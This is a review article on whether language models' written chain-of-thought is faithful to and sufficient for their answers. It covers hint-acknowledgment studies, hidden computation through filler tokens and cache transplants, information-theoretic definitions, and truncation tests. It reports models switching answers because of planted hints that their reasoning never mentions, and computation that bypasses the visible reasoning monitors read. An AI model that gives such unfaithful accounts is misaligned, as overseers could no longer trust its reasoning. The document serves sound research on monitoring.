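# Faithfulness and State Sufficiency of Intermediate Reasoning in Language Models

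## How written reasoning feeds into an answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that a large language model writes before it gives a final answer. On a multiple-choice chemistry question, a model may write a page of calculations, doubts and checks before giving a letter as its answer. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models, and writing out their reasoning first makes them more accurate on mathematics, science and programming. People also read this text to find out why a model answered as it did, and developers run automatic monitors over it to catch misbehaviour.

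Both uses depend on how the text relates to the answer. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and sufficient, roughly, if the text that remains available settles the answer by itself. Sufficiency matters in practice when a system deletes the reasoning, for instance to save memory, and the model must continue from what is left. We write R for the reasoning, A for the answer, and Q for the question, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to reason, including any hint.

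### Tokens, attention and the cache

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces them one at a time. The network takes the sequence so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, the program appends it, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Each run is a forward pass. The model writes its reasoning and its answer by the same procedure, so the probability of a whole output is a long product with one factor per token, as *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out. In short form:

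P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The last factor matters most here. The answer depends on both the question and the written reasoning, but the formula doesn't specify how much it depends on each. The model could base its answer entirely on the reasoning or entirely on the question.

Attention lets a language model use both the question and its written reasoning when it answers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each token position has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares the newest position's query with the keys of all the positions up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. When the network chooses the answer letter, it can therefore draw on a figure in the question and a line halfway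 down the reasoning in the same step. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones.

Because of that rule, the keys and values at a position stay the same however much text follows, so programs can store them in a key-value cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that without this cache, the network would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token, and the computation per token would grow with the square of the text's length instead of in proportion to it. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as an exact internal state, meaning that it holds everything the network needs from the preceding text to continue.

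Information can reach the answer from three sources: the words of the reasoning, the hidden states the network computed at those words, and the question itself, which normally stays in the context until the end. The hidden states hold more information than the words because the network computed them with access to the question. For example, the word "therefore" has a different hidden state after a question about Mozart than after one about tungsten. If an experimenter removes one source and leaves the others in place, the model's answers may hardly change.

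### The token sequence as state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to illustrate its account of what the reasoning is for. Someone is solving a problem written on a whiteboard, but their memory resets completely every ten seconds. In each interval, they may read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private shorthand, and would do some of the work in their head without recording it.

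The network's depth limits how much computation a language model can do in one forward pass, so a problem that needs more has to be spread over several passes. Levy and colleagues write this process as S₀ = the user's input and Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where M is the network and ⊕ means "append". M receives only the sequence Sₖ at each step, so all information from earlier passes has to reach it through the tokens.

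Levy and colleagues answer that the cache is not a counterexample, even though it persists between passes, because the network could recompute everything in it from the tokens. Deleting the cache and running the same tokens through the network again produces the same keys and values, so the cache saves time without adding information.

Even so, the model need not use the text in the way a reader would interpret it. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. It needs those numbers, but they don't explain how it got to 42, because the rule for combining them isn't written down. A variant could compute two entries per step and write down only the second. Another could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still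 reach 42, but a reader who didn't know about the added 10 would misread the numbers.

This argument is about what is possible, not how often real models do anything of the kind. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the hypothesis that training on huge amounts of ordinary language inclines models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses.

In the limiting case, though, the words before an answer certainly mean nothing. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put rows of dots between a question and the slot for its answer, and let the model write no reasoning. The dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Attention patterns showed that information from the question reached the answer position through the dots. Without dots, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question.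 With 100 dots, the question's share at the same layer fell to 3–4% and the dots received 18%, while the dots themselves attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues then took pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", which added the same number to different facts, and copied the cache at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place in the model's ranking to 11th, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer.

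Other models show smaller gains. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models with meaningless filler and found accuracy gains of up to 13 percentage points. But in one multiplication setting, the gain remained when they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so it cannot have come from the model working on the question at those positions. The cache transplants are better evidence of hidden computation than the accuracy gains.

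The dots fit the State over Tokens account if the state includes the question as well as the dots. The hidden states at the dots can be recomputed from the question and the dots together, but nothing useful can be recomputed from the dots alone. The cache therefore adds no information to the full sequence S, which includes the question, but it may add a great deal to the reasoning alone. If a program deletes the question but keeps the old cache entries for the reasoning, information from the question remains available. Recomputing those entries from the remaining text leaves only what that text conveys.

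Models also differ in how much of their work passes through the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors. Press reports attributed this to a looped design, which does more computation before each token, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Extra computation per pass would reduce the share of the work that needs written reasoning, but words would still be the only thing carried over from one pass to the next. That would no longer be true of a model that fed its hidden states forward in place of tokens. Researchers have built such models experimentally, but Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to work that way.

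### A hint that the reasoning leaves out

Suppose a model writes a page of reasoning about a multiple-choice chemistry question and picks B. Someone then adds a line to the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The model now writes a page arguing for D and picks D, but never mentions the professor. A reader would conclude that the model picked D because of the chemistry.

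Miles Turpin and colleagues documented this failure in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biases to the prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the correct option followed a pattern. The biases influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

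Later reasoning models acknowledge hints more often. James Chua and Owain Evans, in an early 2025 research note called *Inference-Time-Compute*, counted only the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, two reasoning models acknowledged it in 52% and 47% of those cases, compared with 13% for the best of six ordinary models. Chua and Evans also found that answers switched by chance 1–5% of the time, compared with roughly 10–30% when a hint was present.

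The largest recent measurement of this type comes from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, first plain and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. The hint changed the answer to its target 10,276 times. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the hint acknowledged in the reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The kind of hint made a large difference:

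| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall figure depends on how acknowledgment is classified. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied two other classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got acknowledgment rates of 74.4% and 82.6%. The hints were also more obvious than in earlier work, which probably raised the rate. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them, compared with the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues measured in 2025. With obvious hints, the reasoning omits the cause of about a sixth to a third of the altered answers, and that share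 would probably be higher with subtler hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower acknowledgment rate, 20.7% across 11 models, but it counts every trial with a hint, including those where the hint had no effect and there was little to report.

Mentioning a hint is a lenient standard for faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one, looking for a stated decision to tailor the answer to a user's preference. In all 15 open-weight models they tested, such statements were less common when the preference came through a tool, such as in a retrieved email, than when the same text was in the user's message.

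The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X") to questions that the model otherwise gets right. For the final version of Tulu-3, reasoning before answering cut the rate at which the model gave in from 0.90 to 0.01 on arithmetic, but only from 0.96 to 0.65 on knowledge questions. Across Tulu-3 and a second model, OLMo-2, 109 chains of reasoning on knowledge questions ended with the user's answer. A keyword search flagged two of them, and neither referred to the user's suggestion. The model can derive the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the user's opinion has less influence than when the model only half remembers a fact.

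Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every such omission unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced it. When they sampled up to 16 chains per question, one small model's chance of mentioning the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%. Extra samples hardly helped for hints planted in metadata or formatting. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the reasoning, by changing which arguments the model writes down.

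When a hint in the question changes a model's answer, the hint may have changed the reasoning, which then produced the answer. Or the hint may have influenced the answer directly, because the model can still read the question when it answers. The transcript can look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changes.

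### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory can measure these routes. Entropy, H(A), measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 2 bits for four equally likely options and 0 for a certain answer. H(A|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is known. Conditional mutual information, I(Q;A|R), is how much further that uncertainty falls, on average, once the question is known too. If the reasoning always leaves B and D equally likely and the professor's line in the question always decides between them, it is 1 bit. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. It is about 0.53 bits between a model that gives two options 90% and 10% and one that gives them 50% each.

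### Rewarding only the outcome

Much of the training behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Young lists as part of the training of DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable, often with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If all eight attempts succeed or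 all eight fail, every score is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. In the basic form, every token of an attempt gets the same score, so a wrong step in an attempt that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as a sound one. As Levy and colleagues point out, such training puts no specific constraint on the reasoning as long as it serves the final answer.

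## What it means for reasoning to be sufficient

Researchers use "sufficient" in two ways. In the first, reasoning is sufficient if it still determines the answer after an experimenter deletes the question. The second applies to the committed state, S, which is visible text that the model writes after its reasoning and carries forward. S is sufficient if the model is no less likely to reach a correct result with only the question and S than when it also has the reasoning.

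A text can be sufficient when the model also has the question but insufficient when the question is deleted. Suppose a model's reasoning on a chemistry question ends with "so it's D", and its committed state reads only "the second reagent in the list runs out first". The reasoning still gives D without the question. The committed state is useless without the question, which contains the list of reagents, but it may be all the model needs when the question is present. The definitions below mostly concern the reasoning, with the question deleted.

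### Fisher's sufficient statistic

The term "sufficient" comes from statistics. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) described the purpose of statistical methods as reducing data to a few quantities that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. A statistic is any quantity computed from a sample. Fisher called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample gives additional information about the value being estimated. If someone tosses a coin ten times, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, because the order of heads and tails adds no information about it.

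However, the number of heads doesn't determine the coin's bias. Seven heads in ten tosses leave the bias quite uncertain, and the full list of tosses would leave it just as uncertain.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, gives a modern version of the condition, in which a statistic of a source is sufficient for a target when the source adds no information about the target once the statistic is known. If the source is the question Q, the target is the answer A and the statistic is the reasoning R, the condition is I(Q;A|R) = 0. Sufficiency is always relative to a particular target, so reasoning that is sufficient for the answer letter may not be sufficient for a follow-up question about the same molecule.

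The sample fixes a statistic such as the number of heads, but a model can write different reasoning each time it gets the same question. *Learning Robust Representations* proves that, in the classical case, if R adds nothing about A beyond what Q contains, then I(Q;A|R) = 0 exactly when Q and R have the same amount of information about A.

The proof in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) depends on that premise, and sampled reasoning can break it. Suppose a question leaves B and D equally likely, and the model settles on one of them at random partway through its reasoning. The question then provides no information about which letter the model will give, while the reasoning provides 1 bit. Although these amounts differ, I(Q;A|R) is still zero, because the question adds nothing once the reasoning is known. I(Q;A|R) is therefore the right quantity to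 use for sampled reasoning.

### Three properties of faithful reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a matter of routes. In faithful reasoning, information from the question reaches the answer through the written reasoning, and no shortcut leads directly from the question to the answer. They break this down into three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A|R) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
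- **Completeness:** I(Q;A|R) is close to zero, so the question adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Fisher's classical sufficiency corresponds to what Jia and colleagues call completeness. What they call sufficiency is stronger, because it also requires the remaining uncertainty to be small.

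Completeness is equivalent to a statement about probabilities:

p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R)

The conditional mutual information I(Q;A|R) is the average KL divergence of p(A|Q,R) from p(A|R), so it is zero only when the two distributions are equal for every question and reasoning that occur together. The average runs over a population of questions. For one fixed question, Q is constant and I(Q;A|R) is zero whatever the model does.

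The population of questions also matters because I(Q;A|R) can't exceed H(Q|R), the uncertainty about the question that remains once the reasoning is known. If a model begins its reasoning by copying out the whole question, H(Q|R) is zero, so the reasoning is complete even if it does nothing to solve the problem. If the copy leaves out a hint, I(Q;A|R) can be positive.

Unlike testing sufficiency, testing necessity requires an intervention on the reasoning. In one experiment, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another question, and the probability of the original answer fell on average in every model tested.

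### The entropy identity

As a formula, the definition of conditional mutual information is:

I(Q;A|R) = H(A|R) − H(A|Q,R)

Moving the last term to the other side gives

H(A|R) = I(Q;A|R) + H(A|Q,R)

The uncertainty about the answer that remains once the reasoning is known has two parts. Knowing the question as well would remove one part. The other is randomness that remains even when both the question and the reasoning are known, for instance because the program samples the final answer letter.

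Neither part of H(A|R) can be negative, so if H(A|R) is zero, both parts are zero and the reasoning is both sufficient and complete. Reasoning can be sufficient without being complete, because the answer may still be random even when the question adds nothing. If the program always picks the most probable token when it writes the answer, H(A|Q,R) is zero, so H(A|R) equals I(A;Q|R) and the reasoning is sufficient exactly when it is complete.

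### Two bits and their XOR

In a simple example, the question consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Before anyone sees the question or the reasoning, the answer's entropy is 1 bit.

Suppose first that the model writes "the bits differ, so 1" or "the bits match, so 0", and then copies its answer from that sentence. The reasoning determines the answer, so H(A|R) is 0, and by the identity the other two terms are also 0. If an experimenter changes the stated result, the answer changes too.

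Now suppose the model writes only "the first bit is 0" and combines that bit with the second one, which it reads from the question. Given only this reasoning, both answers are equally likely, so H(A|R) is 1 bit. Given the question as well, the answer is certain, so H(A|Q,R) is 0 and I(Q;A|R) is 1 bit. The copied bit alone provides no information about the answer, even though the model uses it and changing it reverses the answer.

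A model can also write its reasoning after it has already worked out the answer. It computes the XOR internally from the question, writes "the bits differ, so 1", and then computes the XOR from the question again instead of copying the written result. Its transcripts and all three quantities are the same as those of the model that copies its stated result. But if an experimenter changes the sentence, this model's answer stays the same.

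| What the model does | H(A\|R) | I(Q;A\|R) | H(A\|Q,R) | Does editing the reasoning change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the result and copies it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Copies one bit and reads the other from the question | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| States the result, but answers from the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Writes "let me think" and answers at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Unedited transcripts, however many there are, cannot distinguish the model that copies its result from the one that answers from the question. When the bits are 0 and 0, both models always write that the result is 0, so they would behave differently only if someone edited the reasoning to say 1. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls reasoning "epiphenomenal" if it accompanies an answer without contributing to it, and looks for such reasoning by cutting the text off after successive sentences.

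### Are the properties independent?

Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent. Reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary, trivially complete when the outputs are uninformative, or necessary while leaving out relevant information from the question. The XOR table has an example of each.

Sufficiency, necessity and completeness would be fully independent only if all eight combinations of them were possible. If sufficiency is defined exactly, as H(A|R) = 0, and all the quantities come from one joint distribution of questions, reasoning and answers, the identity implies that sufficient reasoning is also complete. This rules out the two combinations in which reasoning is sufficient but incomplete. The other six can all occur, so necessity is independent of the other two properties.

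In practice H(A|R) is low but not zero, and the identity then implies that I(Q;A|R) is at most H(A|R). An average of 0.1 bits can still matter to a monitor looking for rare misbehaviour, because it could come from a shortcut that decides between two equally likely answers on one question in ten and has no effect on the others.

Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency as the entropy of the answer under an outside model, q, which reads the reasoning without the question. They chose an outside model to avoid circularity and to test whether the reasoning is informative to another reader. But this entropy is computed from q's distribution, while the other terms of the identity are computed from the distribution of the model that wrote the reasoning, so the identity no longer relates them.

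The entropy of q can be too low or too high. If the reasoning weighs B against D and the original model chooses between them using a hint in the question, q may put nearly all its probability on D because D came last. Its entropy is then near zero, even though the reasoning leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning is in a shorthand that q can't interpret, q's entropy may be high even though the text settles the answer. A safer score is the average of −log₂ q(A|R) over the answers the original model gave. This equals H(A|R) plus the average KL divergence from the original model's answer distribution to q's, so it can overstate the true uncertainty but never understate it.

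Measurements made with an outside model can show all eight combinations, including low entropy alongside a strong shortcut. Jia and colleagues' claim is therefore right about their measurements, but not about the exact properties.

They tested the entropy measure on two models, using difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as rated by judge models. Qwen3-8B also had the lower entropy, as the theory predicts. The difference was statistically significant, but a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time.

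### "The answer is 42"

The easiest way to make reasoning sufficient is to put the answer in it. If a model writes only "The answer is 42" and then answers 42, H(A|R) is zero. The same is true in the classical theory, where Armstrong shows that when the source determines the target, the target itself is a sufficient statistic. A search for the shortest sufficient part of a long chain would therefore tend to find the sentence that states the answer.

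Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deal with this by adding a second requirement, attainability. They take a subset of the steps in a chain, keep them in order, and add a phrase such as "So the answer is". The model completes this text five times, and the subset's sufficiency is the fraction of completions with the correct answer. Because the question stays in the prompt, this tests whether the question and the retained steps are sufficient together without the other steps. It also measures agreement with the correct answer rather than with the model's original answer.

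Attainability measures how naturally the subset follows from the question. It uses perplexity, which is a per-token measure of how improbable a text is for the model. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as improbable as one pick from four equally likely options. For a subset T,

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T|Q) − PPL(full chain|Q)] / [PPL(direct answer|Q) − PPL(full chain|Q)]

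For attainability, the full chain scores 1 and a bare statement of the correct answer scores 0. If the full chain had a perplexity of 1.5 and the bare answer 11.5, a subset with a perplexity of 2.5 would score 0.9. Nikankin and colleagues require a score of at least 0.8 for both sufficiency and attainability. "The answer is 42" meets the sufficiency threshold but not the attainability threshold, because on a hard problem the model is unlikely to write the correct answer straight after the question.

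They also take precautions outside the formula. They keep only problems that the model fails at least four times in five without reasoning. They delete every step that states the answer or is enough on its own to produce it, and discard chains that no longer work without those steps. Then they cut each chain at the earliest point where it meets both thresholds, and remove steps one at a time as long as the remaining steps still meet both.

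Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, using the model's gradients to choose which steps to remove left between 18% and 31% of the shortened chain. Removing steps in random order did almost as well, leaving 22% to 33%, and in one of the ten comparisons it left less than the gradient method. It is therefore doubtful that each chain has a single essential core, and several different small subsets of steps may be enough.

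Attainability rules out unsupported answers, but it doesn't establish that the model used the remaining steps. The model could settle on an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it that is both probable and sufficient.

### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

A causal definition goes further, because it compares what happens with the reasoning in place to what would happen with something else there. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt definitions from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. They write do(R) for an intervention that puts the reasoning R in place, whatever the model would have written. With y for the correct answer, the probability of sufficiency is

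PS = P(A would be y under do(R) | A ≠ y with other reasoning, Q)

So PS is the probability that inserting R would have corrected the model's answer, given that its reasoning was missing or faulty and its answer was wrong.

The probability of necessity applies to a single step in a chain that led to the correct answer. An experimenter corrupts the step, keeps everything before it, and lets the model write the rest again. If R′ is the resulting chain, then

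PN = P(A would not be y under do(R′) | A = y with R, Q)

Yu and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity in PNS, the probability that the answer would be correct with R and wrong with R′. This is hard to measure because no single run can contain both chains. If R gives the correct answer 90% of the time and R′ gives a wrong one 50% of the time, PNS could be anywhere from 40% to 50%, depending on how the two outcomes are correlated. But if R always gives the correct answer, PNS is exactly the probability that R′ gives a wrong one.

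The pruning method relies on this special case. It sets PS to 1 if the original chain produced the correct answer and to 0 otherwise, so it treats a single success as proof that the chain is certain to be sufficient. It then corrupts each step, generates several continuations, and drops the step if a validation model accepts too many of them.

That shortcut loses the distinction between a model that uses its stated result and one that doesn't. In the XOR example, the model that copies its stated result answers incorrectly when the statement is wrong, and inserting the correct statement fixes the answer, so its PS is 1. The model that answers from the question is never wrong, so the original definition has no cases to apply to and its PS is undefined. The simplified version gives both models a PS of 1. Only PN can then separate them, but a low PN may mean either that the model did not use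 the step or that it detected the corruption and recomputed the step.

The method shortens reasoning well. In one setting on grade-school mathematics, it cut the average chain from 113.8 tokens to 26.6, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. But the procedure takes the correct answer as an input, so the accuracy gain doesn't show how a model would do on new questions. Training a model on the shortened chains is a better test of that. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model on 1,229 pruned chains. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, its average fell from 77 steps to 33, while accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned chains gave a higher accuracy, 81.6%, with an average of 55 steps.

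### Splitting the information step by step

All the measures so far concern only what explains the answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) also look at how each step depends on the steps before it. They have a strong language model read the chain and mark, for each step, a minimal set of earlier steps that justify it, which they call the step's semantic support. If step 6 says that the total is 12 because of the figures in steps 2 and 5, those two steps are its support.

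With σᵢ for the support of step Rᵢ, the information that all the earlier steps give about Rᵢ splits into two parts:

I(Rᵢ; all earlier steps | Q) = I(Rᵢ; σᵢ | Q) + I(Rᵢ; other earlier steps | Q, σᵢ)

The first part is dependence explained by the written argument, which Liu and colleagues count as faithful. The second is dependence on steps that aren't cited in the argument, which they count as unfaithful. If the wording of step 3 also makes "12" more likely, that influence counts toward the second part. They sum each part over all the steps and the answer to get the faithful total, D₂, and the unfaithful total, D₁. The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), and it can also be computed for a single step or for the answer alone. A separate split distinguishes steps that lead to the answer from detours.

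To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave a model private information and told it not to mention receiving it. In one condition, the prompt said an expert endorsed the model's original answer. The unfaithfulness score for the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that require several facts, while the score for the whole chain didn't rise. In another, the model received an outline of intermediate goals, and the whole-chain score rose by about one point on the two mathematics sets and from 26.0% to 32.8% on the factual questions. The score therefore changed roughly where the hidden information should have had an effect.

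However, every term is conditional on the question, so the split measures dependence among the steps but not the direct route from the question to the answer. In the XOR example, the question determines everything, so D₁ and D₂ are both zero whether or not the model uses its reasoning. The score presumably detects a private hint only indirectly, because the hint changes how much the answer depends on the different steps.

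The score is also more closely related to uncertainty than to correctness. Across models and datasets, unfaithfulness at the answer had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.80 with the answer's entropy, but no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right. Some of that correlation is probably a mathematical consequence of the measure, since mutual information with the answer cannot exceed the answer's entropy, which is small when the answer is nearly certain.

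### Why sufficiency is weaker than faithfulness

The XOR model that answers from the question gives a simple example of reasoning that is sufficient but not faithful. The reasoning fully determines the answer, but the model does not use it to produce the answer.

Requiring completeness and necessity as well as sufficiency rules out some unfaithful reasoning, but not all of it. In the earlier example, the question includes a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. In the case Jia and colleagues use, the hint changes the answer but barely changes the reasoning, so completeness fails because only the question explains the switch. But the hint could instead lead the model to write a page of chemistry arguing for D and then take its answer from that page. The page would then determine the answer, the question would add nothing, and editing the page to argue for B would change the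 answer to B. All three properties would hold, but the reader still wouldn't learn that the page argues for D because of the professor's opinion.

Text can also have these properties when its words don't have their ordinary meanings. The program described earlier, which adds 10 to every number it writes down, still writes enough to continue the sequence, and changing that text would change the result.

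Reasoning can also be honest without being sufficient. A model might write "I'm not sure about the chemistry, so I'll go with the professor" and answer D. That account is faithful, but someone who read it without the question couldn't tell which of the four letters the professor had chosen. Jia and colleagues hold that faithful reasoning needs all three properties. This makes sense if the reasoning has to contain all the information itself, but it is too strict if the reasoning only has to show a reader who can also see the question where the answer came from.

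## Tests that cut, alter or unlearn the reasoning

Most tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning work by changing the text of that reasoning. The others change the model's weights, its hidden states or the question.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The reasoning stops early | Question, weights, earlier sentences | Whether the answer matches the original |
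| Inserted mistake | One sentence, and whatever the model writes after it | Question, weights, earlier sentences | Whether the answer changes |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Question, weights, meaning | Accuracy |
| Filler | Dots replace the reasoning | Question, weights | Accuracy |
| Planted argument | The reasoning opens with a case for a wrong answer | Question, weights | Which answer each later part supports |
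| Unlearning | The weights | The question, with no written reasoning | Whether the direct answer changes |
| Feature ablation | The hidden state at one layer | Question, weights | The probability of the answer |
| Simulation | The question | The original reasoning, which a second model reads | Whether the second model predicts the new answer |

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed the first four tests in the table. They sampled 100 chains of reasoning per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The chains averaged about four sentences, whereas a current reasoning model may write pages.

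For the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence, and once before the first, and made the model answer immediately. They checked whether this early answer matched the answer after the full chain. If the answer stops changing early on, the rest of the chain is probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it when the answer was in effect already settled. For each benchmark, they plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning kept, and measured the area above the curve. This area is 0 if cutting never changes the answer, and it grows the longer the answer keeps changing.

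In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the chain of thought so that it contained a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

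| Benchmark | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science benchmarks. How often it changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

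Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to check whether reasoning could help for reasons other than its content. Extra tokens give the network more computation, so they replaced the reasoning with dots, and accuracy didn't rise. Dots did help some larger models in the 2026 experiments described earlier, so this result doesn't hold for every model. The wording could also carry a hidden code, so Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the first part of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model then finished the chain. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so a code in the wording is unlikely to explain the accuracy gain in that model.

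Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer changed when the model was allowed to reason first. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, larger models and easier sums both led to fewer changes. A model that can already solve a problem without writing out its reasoning relies less on the text, so a score from these tests describes a particular model on a particular task. They presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They had no independent way to observe the model's real process, so they couldn't confirm that any chain of reasoning was faithful.

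### The point after which the rest adds nothing

Truncation is a rough way of locating a boundary that He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, define exactly. For a chain of sentences, the boundary is

τ* = min { t : I(A; R_{>t} | Q, Z_t) = 0 }

Here R_{>t} is everything after sentence t, and Z_t is a compressed representation of the text up to that point. If we replace Z_t with the text itself, the condition becomes I(A; rest | Q, prefix) = 0. As with completeness, this means that given the question and the prefix, the rest doesn't change the probability of any answer.

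Taken literally, this definition fails on the traces that He and colleagues study, which are all solutions to mathematics problems that end in the correct answer. If each problem has one correct answer, the question alone determines it, so H(A|Q) is zero and the condition holds before the first sentence of the trace. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the answer is to work out. The boundary is useful only relative to a reader with limited ability. In practice, He and colleagues use such a reader, giving a fixed evaluator model longer and longer prefixes and measuring the probability it assigns to the final answer.

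In a truncation test, the tested model is its own reader. This raises some difficulties:

- An early answer that matches the final one isn't enough, because the model may move from D to B and back again. The estimate should be the earliest cut after which the answer never changes.
- Even then, the probability of D may still be rising from 55% to 99%, so it's better to compare probabilities than to compare letters.
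- The exact condition covers every continuation that the model might write, but a truncation test usually compares the prefix with only one.
- A model that would have gone on to check its work has to guess when the experimenter stops it.

He and colleagues collected 4,780 correct traces and removed the sentences that a 27-billion-parameter model marked as coming after the conclusion. The evaluator's probability for the correct answer rose steadily over the sentences they kept, but the removed sentences lowered it.

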